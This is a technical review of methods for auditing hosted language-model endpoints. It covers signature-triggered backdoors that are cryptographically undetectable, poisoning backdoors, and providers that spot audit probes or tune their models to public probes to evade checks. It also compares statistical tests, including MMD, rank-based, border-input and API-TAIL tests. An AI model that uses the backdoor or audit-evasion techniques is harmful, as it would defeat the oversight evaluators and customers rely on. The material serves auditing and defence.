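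The survey *SoK* (2024) defines undetectability as a guarantee against every efficient tester without the key. The tester may choose each prompt after seeing the previous answers, and the scheme sets no limit on queries in advance. *SoK* notes that an undetectable watermark must preserve quality by every efficiently computable measure, because a drop in any such measure would reveal the watermark. By the same reasoning, an efficient equality test will flag a watermarked endpoint essentially no more often than an unwatermarked one. Given enough text, the key holder can still separate the two almost perfectly, so the total variation distance between their outputs is close to 1.

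The theorem doesn't give a provider a way to save money by substituting a cheaper model, because the construction doesn't make a cheaper model's answers look like the claimed model's. The provider still has to run the claimed model to get the token probabilities, and the watermark changes only the source of the random numbers.

### Backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a secret mark. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. Their main construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check:

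1. The model treats its input as three parts: the application itself, a requested decision and a space for a signature.
2. It checks whether the last part is a valid signature of the other two.
3. If so, it returns the requested decision. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer.

If one-way functions exist, this construction works for every training procedure, and no efficient tester with query access can tell the backdoored model from the original. Even someone who reads the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, though they may notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the backdoor from people who inspect the weights, but only for two simple types of network with random features, and only under stronger assumptions that particular mathematical problems are hard.

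On any input without a valid signature, the TV between the two models is zero. A simplified version of the construction replaces the signature with n yes-or-no conditions on the input, and any given input meets all n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 128, an auditor who sent a billion requests a second for a century would have a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of triggering the backdoor.

The theorem is about classifiers, but the argument also applies to a hosted language model, where the trick is even easier. The provider can leave the model unchanged and put the signature check in ordinary software in front of it. A buyer's normal requests would never trigger it, but a safety evaluator can't rule out such a trigger from outputs, no matter how many prompts the model passes.

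Not every way of planting a backdoor gives this protection. Many attackers use poisoning, adding examples with false labels to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the secret rule enters training only through the labels, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The defender can do this by running the attacker's training procedure, because the attack works only if that procedure can learn the rule from those examples.

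Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance. This is little reassurance to someone auditing an endpoint, because the auditor has no examples of the trigger and the provider can write the rule directly into software.

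### Providers that recognise an audit

A dishonest provider can pass an audit without cryptography if it can tell which requests come from the auditor. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner distinguishes three kinds of provider. An oblivious provider substitutes a cheaper model and ignores audits. A filtering provider recognises probes and answers them with the genuine model. An emulating provider tries to make its substitute reproduce the claimed model's answer distributions.

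The sample-size calculations apply directly to the oblivious provider, but they fail against the filtering provider because its endpoint draws from the claimed model's distribution P on every probe it recognises. On those probes, the TV is zero and the overlap B is 1, so Bᴺ is 1 for any number of responses N. By Le Cam's lemma, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate then sum to at least 1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore catches this provider at most 5% of the time, however many responses the auditor collects.

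The auditor's reply is to send probes that look like ordinary traffic. Bruckner's probes are everyday requests, such as naming a random colour, which an auditor can reword or translate without limit. To see what this achieves, apply Le Cam's lemma to the provider, who is now the one running a test. Suppose the provider sends a fraction a of probes and a fraction b of ordinary requests to the genuine model. If d is the TV between probes and ordinary requests, then

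a − b ≤ d.

When d is zero, a can't exceed b. A provider that wants to answer 90% of probes with the genuine model must then also use it for at least 90% of its customers' requests. This limits the provider to partial substitution at ρ = 0.1, which saves much less money and which a tester can still detect with enough responses.

This bound applies to a single request, but an audit needs many. A batch of requests from one account can be easy to recognise even if each looks ordinary, because evidence adds up across requests just as it does across the responses an auditor collects. A typical audit in Bruckner's protocol sends 240 requests, each asking for a one-word answer and limited to 16 tokens, and few customers send anything similar. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore advise auditors to vary their accounts, locations, network addresses and patterns of use.

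Rewording a question may change a model's answer, such as its favourite colour, and the auditor then has to ask the reference every new version too. Bruckner leaves an experiment on this to future work and claims only to make evasion harder, without a cryptographic guarantee.

Bruckner also argues that an emulating provider is hardly a threat, because matching the claimed model on arbitrary everyday prompts amounts to running it. This would be true by definition if the match held on every prompt, but the provider only has to match the claimed model on the kinds of prompt that auditors use. A small model could learn to name each colour or city as often as the claimed model does and still write much worse code. Bruckner doesn't prove that imitating one-word answers costs as much as serving the claimed model, so his argument is weaker when auditors' prompts are less varied.

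### Referential security

The same problem arises when the provider is the model's developer and the question is whether the model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis call their approach to it referential security. In their terms, an identifier such as a model name is stable if it refers to the same system configuration throughout the period, region or group of users that matters. A safety claim is bound if it relies on a stable identifier, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that someone tested, but later readers can't tell whether they are using that system.

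Model names fail this standard in normal use. OpenAI's older interface returns a short string with each answer, called system_fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt, settings and account fixed. Each of the six model names they queried returned between 37 and 223 different strings. Even the most consistent name, a dated snapshot that should never change, returned its most common string only 18.8% of the time.

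OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the string depends on, so a new string doesn't prove that the answers have changed. An evaluator's finding about outputs still holds if the new configuration is functionally equivalent to the old one, meaning that it has the same output distribution.

In the adversarial case that Ristea and Mavroudis consider, a provider changes a system and then tunes the new version to match the old one on the probes it expects. They conclude that no probe-based method can defeat a provider that has optimised against it. For probes the provider knows about, this follows because the total variation distance (TV) between the two versions' outputs is zero. The conclusion is too strong for probes the provider hasn't anticipated, and their own proposal relies on such probes. They propose publishing some probes, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a rotating set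 private. If the private probes show a change and the public ones don't, the provider has probably tuned its system to the public set.

The provider may still be able to identify the private probes. To compare the new system with the old one, an auditor needs answers recorded before the change, so the provider has already received every useful private probe at least once and may still have it in its logs. The auditor relies on the provider not picking those probes out from millions of other requests. Ristea and Mavroudis accept that proof that holds up against a determined provider requires something other than outputs, such as hardware attestation.

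### Identification in the limit

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) make a more sweeping claim in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, that nobody can trace text to a model even with unlimited data. They build on work by Gold (1967) and Angluin (1980) on how a learner could identify a language from examples. They represent a model by the set of texts it can produce. An investigator sees an endless sequence in which every text in that set appears at least once, and names a model after each text. The investigator identifies the model in the limit if, from some point on, every answer is the right model.

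In a simple example, every text is a row of x's. For every k, model k can write rows of up to k letters, and one other model has no limit. If the longest row so far has 50 letters, both model 50 and the unlimited model fit. An investigator who settles on the unlimited model may be wrong and never find out. One who always names the smallest model that fits will keep changing the answer forever if the true model is the unlimited one. More generally, Angluin's theorem shows that identification requires each candidate to have a finite "tell-tale" set of texts that no smaller candidate can produce in full.

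To apply this to language models, Cebrian and colleagues assume that someone can fine-tune a base model to produce any chosen finite set of texts and nothing else. Without truncation, real models can't do this, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Fine-tuning can then make a text extremely unlikely but not impossible. Truncation does rule texts out, but endpoints also limit the length of their answers, so there are only finitely many possible texts and finitely many sets to choose between. Cebrian and colleagues prove that identification succeeds in that case.

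Their new theorem covers just two models, which can produce the same texts but with different probabilities. Both again write rows of x's. By their formulas, the first writes a row of odd length half the time and the second five-sixths of the time. According to the theorem, no investigator can be sure of telling them apart, because an adversary can present the rows in order of length and so hide how often each occurs.

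These two models are easy to tell apart with independent draws. The TV between them is 1/3, and if the investigator names the second model whenever at least 15 of 21 rows have odd length, both error rates are below 5%. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would reveal the frequencies. Their theorem applies to an investigator who sees only the posts that a propagandist chose to publish, not to an auditor who sends prompts and counts the answers.

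They also argue that there are too many candidates. From 359 models and 112 datasets known in January 2025, they count more than 30,000 possible models if each open one is fine-tuned on at most one dataset, and about 10 million with up to three. Most of these may never have existed. The number of responses needed also grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. With M candidates whose overlap on one response is at most B, the chance of choosing the wrong one after N responses is at most (M − 1) · Bᴺ, if the investigator can compute each candidate's probabilities. For B = 0.995, as in the earlier example of 50% against 60%, this bound falls to 5% after about 2,600 responses for 30,000 candidates and about 3,800 for 10 million.

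Computing time isn't a barrier to testing a single text, either. They estimate that the Frontier supercomputer could score a text of 100,000 tokens against every known model in about 1.3 seconds, though they say the real time would be several times longer. Their figure of 200 years is for scoring everything that American users generate in a year.

Fine-tuned copies can be so similar that they are hard to tell apart. An investigator needs about 100 times as many responses to separate two copies with an overlap of 0.99995 as to separate two with an overlap of 0.995.

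## Experiments: testing an endpoint against a reference

Practical equality tests differ in which features of the answers they compare. Gao and colleagues compare the tokens in each position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how predictable each answer is under the reference model. Both groups tried their tests on open models they had altered themselves, so they knew the correct result in advance.

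### Comparing answers position by position

An auditor can run the test of Gao and colleagues in five steps.

1. Choose the prompts. The main experiments use 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference and as many from the endpoint, all at temperature 1. With 25 prompts this makes 250 answers a side, each at most 50 tokens long.
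3. For every two answers to the same prompt, count the positions that hold the same token, after padding the shorter answer with a filler token. This count is the Hamming kernel. (A kernel is a measure of how alike two items are.)
4. Combine the counts into the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), given below.
5. Work out the p-value, which is the probability that two samples from one distribution would give an MMD at least this large. Reject the endpoint if it is below 0.05.

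The statistic is

MMD = (mean agreement within the reference's answers) + (mean agreement within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (mean agreement between the two sides).

Suppose a single prompt asks for the weather in five words, each word is one token, and each side answers three times.

| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| The sky is grey today | It is grey outside today |
| The sky is clear today | It is cold outside today |
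| The air is cold today | It looks grey outside today |

The top two reference answers agree in four positions, and each agrees with the third in three, so the mean agreement is 10/3. The endpoint's pairs agree in four, four and three positions, so their mean is 11/3. Each reference answer agrees with each endpoint answer only on "today", so the mean between the two sides is 1. "Grey" occurs on both sides but never in the same position, so it doesn't count as an agreement. The MMD is 10/3 + 11/3 − 2 × 1 = 5.

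The permutation method turns this number into a p-value. If both sides drew from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them would tend to give similar values. There are 20 ways to split six answers into two labelled groups of three. The true split and the same split with the labels swapped both give 5, while the other 18 give zero or less, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. This is the smallest p-value possible with three answers a side, so the test can't reject at the 5% level however different the answers look. With four a side, there are 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

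With 250 answers per side, there are too many splits to try them all, so the auditor shuffles the answers at random a few hundred times. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew both samples from the reference 1,000 times and recorded the MMD each time. This requires many more reference answers. When they repeated some experiments with permutation, the power was similar.

A stricter kernel counts only identical answers. With enough data it would detect any difference, but two 50-token answers are rarely identical. On the mixed-language Wikipedia prompts, it detected a four-bit copy 5% of the time, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel.

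With the Hamming kernel, though, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears in each position, so it can miss differences between models. Suppose one model answers "red red" or "blue blue", another answers "red blue" or "blue red", and each chooses between its two answers with equal probability. They never give the same answer, so the total variation distance between them is 1, but their MMD is zero.

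### Which alterations the MMD test caught

Gao and colleagues quantised each model to four and eight bits, and also tried a watermark that favours certain tokens at each step. This kind of watermark shifts the model's probabilities, unlike the undetectable watermarks described earlier. The table gives the power of the test with ten answers per prompt, and its last column gives the false-alarm rate, measured by testing each model against itself.

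| Claimed model | Four-bit copy | Eight-bit copy | Watermarked copy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 47% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 75% | 6% |

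Eight-bit copies are generally harder to detect than four-bit ones. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so rounding to four bits usually changes a model's probabilities more. But the number of bits is a poor predictor of detection. The test always caught an eight-bit Llama-3 70B and almost always missed a four-bit Gemma-2 9B. The two 8B Llama models, one release apart, differ by 71 points in the eight-bit column, and it isn't clear why.

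The reference in these experiments ran at 32 bits, and a 16-bit copy was the hardest alteration to detect. With enough answers, some of the other tests that Gao and colleagues tried reached full power against it, but the Hamming test improved only slowly. The two precisions therefore produce different distributions, but the Hamming test mostly misses the difference because it counts mismatches position by position. Few customers would mind a 16-bit copy, since that precision is commonly accepted, and in their audit of commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues passed any endpoint that matched either version.

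Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, and after one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. This held even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

To test for full substitution, Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, because different models divide text into tokens differently and many endpoints return only text. The test caught swaps between model families 100% of the time. It did worse within the Llama family. When the claimed model was Llama-3.1 70B, the test caught the 8B version only 53% of the time, though a provider trying to cut costs might well choose that substitute. They also found that models from the same family usually give more similar answers than unrelated models of the same size, which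 they attribute to shared training data.

Comparing characters also weakens the test against smaller changes. For Llama-3 8B, power fell from 79% to 30% against the eight-bit copy and from 93% to 38% against the four-bit copy. One likely reason is that swapping a word for a longer one shifts every later character. With 50 answers per prompt instead of ten, power rose to 96% and 100%, respectively.

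The choice of prompts mattered as much as the number of answers. In one comparison, the test detected an eight-bit copy every time on French or Spanish fragments but only 11% of the time on English ones. Gao and colleagues did not find that open-ended tasks were harder than constrained ones such as programming, although they had expected this. They found that power grows with the number of prompts when the number of answers per prompt stays the same, so it seems wise to spread an audit over many prompts when nobody knows which are informative.

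### One answer per prompt

Sending the same fragment ten times makes an audit easy to recognise. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to avoid this. The test also relies more on the reference, which requires only more computing time from the auditor.

1. Take 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and send each one to the endpoint once.
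2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt on the reference, with the same settings. The experiments used temperature 0.5 and a limit of 30 tokens.
3. Score all the answers with the reference's probabilities. At each position, list the possible next tokens from likeliest to least likely and note the place of the token that the answer contains. The score is the average logarithm of these places, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
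4. For each prompt, count the local answers that score lower than the endpoint's answer (L) and those that score the same (E). Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and compute the rank r = (L + U·E)/100.
5. Test whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is one more draw from the distribution that produced the 100 local answers. Its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the local scores, so r is very nearly uniform between 0 and 1. This is true of every prompt, whatever its typical scores, so the auditor can combine single answers to 100 unrelated prompts.

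The random number U breaks ties. Suppose the reference answers a sum with "4" 70% of the time and otherwise gives one less predictable answer. Without U, r would always be close to 0 or 0.7. With U, r falls anywhere from 0 to 0.7 when the answer is "4" and anywhere from 0.7 to 1 otherwise. Since "4" comes up 70% of the time, r is uniform overall. If a substitute answers "4" only half the time, half of its ranks fall in the top 30% of the scale.

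To measure the unevenness, Zhu and colleagues sort the n ranks from smallest to largest and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

which compares each rank with its position in a perfectly even spread. For four ranks the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. Uniform ranks exceed about 0.46 only 5% of the time.

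This test can also miss a substitute, because two models can write different text with the same distribution of scores. Since the test pools ranks across prompts, a substitute that is more predictable than the reference on half the prompts and less predictable on the rest could produce ranks that look uniform overall.

### How the rank test performed

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues report the average power as the fraction ρ of requests that go to the substitute varies from 0 to 1. A test that ignored the answers and flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05. Zhu and colleagues also ran the MMD test with the same number of endpoint requests, using ten prompts with ten answers each.

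| Alteration | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, four-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, four-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, four-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, eight-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, eight-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, eight-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

The rank test did no better than random flagging on the eight-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. It did best against a hidden system prompt meant to switch off a model's refusals, because such a prompt changes the answers to all kinds of requests. It also scored higher than the MMD test in telling apart five open models and in detecting fine-tuning on 500 examples. The effect of fine-tuning was visible within the first of five passes through the data.

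The comparison is somewhat biased toward the rank test, because Zhu and colleagues gave it ten times as many prompts as the MMD test, and Gao and colleagues had found that more prompts increase power. Zhu and colleagues also chose the rank test's score from five candidates by trying them on some of the same altered models used in the comparison. Even so, an auditor who can run the reference locally loses little by using the rank test, and its traffic looks much more like a customer's.

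To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues ran the three unaltered models on a different type of graphics processor. The rank test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, compared with a target of 5% for both. The MMD test was also sensitive to formatting. It rejected Hugging Face's hosted copy of Mistral 7B every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, its rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

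### When the reference is last month's endpoint

An auditor can also use the MMD test to compare an endpoint with its own earlier answers, but monitoring requires repeating the test every day or hour, and 250 long answers each time soon become expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes with 15 answers of one token each.

An auditor can detect a small update from a few answers by sampling at low temperature on border inputs, which are prompts where two next tokens tie for the highest score. Suppose an update raises one of the two scores by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and by the earlier sample-size formula the auditor would need about 430,000 answers to notice. At temperature 0.001, the softmax formula divides the difference by 0.001, so the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%,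 and six answers are enough. If all six are the same, that is strong evidence that the tie has broken, since an unchanged endpoint would give six identical answers only 3% of the time.

Low temperature helps detect a small model update only on prompts where the top tokens are tied. When one token is clearly ahead, an endpoint at low temperature returns it almost every time, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test goes to infinity for tied prompts (for almost every direction of change in the weights) and to zero for all other prompts.

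Exact ties between scores would almost never occur if the scores were real numbers. According to Chauvin and colleagues, they occur in practice because computers round the scores and because the same request can produce slightly different scores from one run to the next. To find ties, an auditor sends many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. If two answers are equally likely, three tries will produce both 75% of the time. Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input among the roughly 2,000 prompts tried.

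The odds that an input was a border input on one provider's endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was also one on another provider's endpoint for the same model. There was almost no such link between different models. An auditor therefore has to search for border inputs again on each endpoint.

The auditor records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then sends each input three more times at every check. In its simplest form, the method reports a change if a token appears in only the old answers or only the new ones. But with three draws from an even tie, one of the two tokens fails to appear a quarter of the time. With five prompts, this rule would therefore flag an unchanged endpoint about 76% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues instead measured the total variation distance between old and new answers on each prompt and averaged it over the five. If all five ties break, the average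 is 0.5. If all five are still even, the average reaches 0.5 only when every prompt gives three identical answers, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

The method was tested on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which had been changed by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, it reached an AUROC of 0.90. The MMD test, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The new method's AUROC was still 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

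An AUROC of 0.90 is not enough to act on a single alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, hourly checks would raise about 440 false alarms a year. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days, they therefore counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change is confirmed by Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that two others, both involving DeepSeek V3, were also model replacements. Seven of the eight changes are unconfirmed, so the number of real changes is unknown.

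### Reading a rejection

A rejection by any of these tests shows only that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference's on the prompts, settings and dates sampled. Wu and colleagues state the same limits for their own test, and add that a rejection doesn't show the endpoint would do worse on real tasks. In the commercial audit by Gao and colleagues, one endpoint that the test flagged on programming prompts solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for the reference.

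A small p-value doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch, since a four-bit copy, a smaller model from the same family and a missing space can all produce the same value. An auditor who has the weights can create variants locally, such as a four-bit copy or a version run at a different temperature, and test the endpoint against each. If the endpoint matches one variant and the test has good power against the rest, the auditor has a plausible technical explanation, but no evidence that the change was deliberate.

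## Experiments: honest variation, partial substitution and evasion

Honest providers run the same model in many ways, which can change its outputs. An auditor needs to know how large these changes can be before treating a difference from the reference as evidence of substitution.

### How honest endpoints differ

Under greedy decoding, a model should always give the same answer to the same prompt. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services hosting Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, requested greedy decoding, and compared the answers with ones they had generated by running the same models. The answers never matched exactly. The researchers attributed the mismatches to small irregularities in GPU computation and to differences between the providers' software.

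Software alone can change a model's outputs substantially. Pape and colleagues used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, yet Ollama and the reference implementation gave different final answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions when running DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama. The share of adversarial prompts that got past its safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. They trace the differences to default settings that change the scores before a token is picked, and to rounding differences from speed optimisations. One changed token early in an answer can change the rest of it. They counted 200 programs and services that run such models, too many for an auditor to keep a reference for each.

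Providers also apply penalties to discourage repetition. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, and a repetition penalty scales those scores down. According to *API-TAIL*, the developer of the Qwen models applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint. At temperature 1, this divides the odds of a used token relative to an unused one by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Comparing that endpoint with a reference that lacks the penalty could therefore make the developer seem to be serving a different model.

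### Hidden system prompts

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how a hidden system prompt affects the two equality tests. They gave five open models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters one of three system messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The reference was the same model without a system message. Since the weights never changed, any rejection would be a false accusation of substitution.

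| Added system message | MMD test rejects | Rank test rejects | Tool-choice test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One short sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The percentages come from so few models that they are a poor estimate of how often a commercial endpoint would fail. The system message did change the distribution of answers, so the tests were working correctly.

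The last column shows Wang and colleagues' own test, which ignores wording. The auditor gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that do the same job under different names. The auditor records which tool the model calls, 50 times for each of 20 tasks, and uses a permutation test to compare the counts with the reference's. Like both text tests, it rejected all 630 pairings of 36 different models. A longer prompt, like those agent software adds, still caused two false rejections among six models.

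To find out how common hidden prompts are, Wang and colleagues used the token counts that services report for billing. They sent short messages to 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers, and compared each reported count with their own. The counts did not match the model's official format on 44% of the endpoints. But only nine endpoints showed a constant surplus, the pattern a fixed hidden prompt would produce. On five of those, the surplus was one token, hardly enough for an instruction.

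### Testing against every legitimate setting

To avoid rejecting an endpoint for honest variation, the auditor can test a composite null hypothesis. Let C be the set of legitimate settings, and let P_c be the distribution of answers that the claimed model gives in setting c. The auditor may reject the endpoint only if its answers are implausible under P_c for every c in C.

This protects honest providers at a cost in power. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α in every setting, then by Le Cam's lemma its power against an endpoint with distribution Q is at most

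α + min_c TV(P_c, Q),

where the distributions cover the whole set of responses that the auditor collects. The legitimate setting closest to the substitute therefore limits the test, even if no provider uses that setting. Someone also has to decide what belongs in C. *API-TAIL* includes copies with four-bit integer weights, while another method, discussed below, treats a four-bit copy as a substitute.

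*API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to recover the lost power by exploiting a difference between honest variation and partial substitution. Temperature, penalties and system prompts affect every answer in a batch, whereas a provider that substitutes another model on a tenth of requests adds a few strange answers to an otherwise normal batch. The method has five steps.

1. Send 200 different prompts to the endpoint, once each. Run the claimed model's weights over every returned answer to get the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position.
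2. Score each answer at temperature T by its standardised surprisal,

   z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

   where sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, Hₜ is the average surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise.
3. Try every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keep the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3.
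5. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, generate answers locally in each legitimate setting, simulate 2,000 honest audits per setting, and find the count that only 5% of them exceed. Use the largest of these counts.

In the toy example with four candidate words, the expected surprise is 1.21 and its standard deviation is 0.53, using natural logarithms. The one-word answer "all" scores −0.7 and "that" scores 2.5. In a 30-token answer where every position has this standard deviation, the standard deviation of the total is about 2.9. One token with a probability of about 1 in 20,000 would raise the whole answer's score above 3 if the other tokens were about as surprising as expected.

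If the scores followed a normal distribution, an honest endpoint would produce a score above 3 about once in 740 answers. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8 such scores in 200 answers. Changing the temperature can't fully undo a repetition penalty or a system prompt, so some honest answers still look odd.

Most of the test's power comes from fitting the temperature. With T fixed at 1, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four experiments. The fitting method also matters. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, gives more weight to answers in which the model has many plausible choices, while *API-TAIL* weights all answers equally. Both methods chose nearly the same temperatures, but on long answers from the Qwen model, maximum likelihood left more oddities in some honest settings. This raised the threshold from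 5 to 10 and lowered power from 0.69 to 0.06.

### What API-TAIL detected

The experiments tested two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, each with short and long answers. For short answers, the auditor set the temperature to 0.5 and allowed at most 30 tokens. For long answers, the auditor kept the provider's default settings and allowed up to 400 tokens.

On 26 commercial endpoints classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 0.069, and most rates were below 0.01. Including the penalties in the pool reduced how often *API-TAIL* flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint, from 27% to 3.5% of audits with short answers.

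*API-TAIL* classes these endpoints as honest based on what their providers advertise and a short check that they obey the temperature setting, but nobody inspected the weights. If one of the providers was substituting models, a missed detection would count as a correct result. The 26 endpoints exclude a Qwen endpoint whose provider documents that it adds a system prompt. *API-TAIL* flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. Its pool of legitimate settings includes a default system prompt, but that one example evidently doesn't cover other system prompts.

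The table gives the power against 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
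| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 cases. The three weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the claimed model's previous release. At ρ = 0.1, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and on short Qwen answers the auditor needs eight odd ones to raise a flag. Ignoring the few odd answers that the claimed model writes itself, about two in five of the substitute's answers must count as odd for the claimed model. An older release of the same model often doesn't write differently enough for that to happen.

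The zero is harder to explain. The same older release, under the same name, was caught 69% of the time when another provider served it. When its developer served it, doubling the requests to 400 didn't help, and the power was only 0.07 even with a quarter of requests substituted. On short answers, where the auditor chose the temperature, the developer's version was if anything slightly easier to catch. My best guess is the developer's default settings, which may keep unlikely tokens out of long answers, but *API-TAIL* doesn't test this. Whatever the cause, how a provider serves a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it picks.

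All the substitution figures come from simulated mixtures. The substitutes' answers came from real services, but the company generated the claimed model's answers locally in the default setting, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when a dishonest provider also applies penalties or a system prompt to the claimed model.

### Why the older tests score zero

*API-TAIL* compared tests on short answers and found that the MMD test of Gao and colleagues and the rank test of Zhu and colleagues both had a power of 0.00 against 10% substitution. Yet Gao and colleagues had caught every swap between model families with their test, and Zhu and colleagues had reported average power above 0.6 for theirs against one four-bit copy.

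Much of the gap comes from differences in the amount of substitution. Gao and colleagues replaced the model on every request, while Zhu and colleagues averaged their results over all fractions from 0 to 1. The MMD statistic shrinks with the square of ρ, so its expected value at 10% substitution is a hundredth of its value at 100%. Cai and colleagues, who had no stake in *API-TAIL*, found the same weakness with an ordinary single reference. They mixed answers from eight-bit copies of two 70B Llama models with answers from the originals. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, no better than flagging endpoints at random.

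The composite null can reduce that 5% to zero, because the threshold has to be high enough to allow for the most unusual legitimate setting. An endpoint near the default setting almost never reaches that threshold, even with a few substituted answers mixed in. Neither older test fits a temperature first, and *API-TAIL* had the same problem when it ran without its temperature fit.

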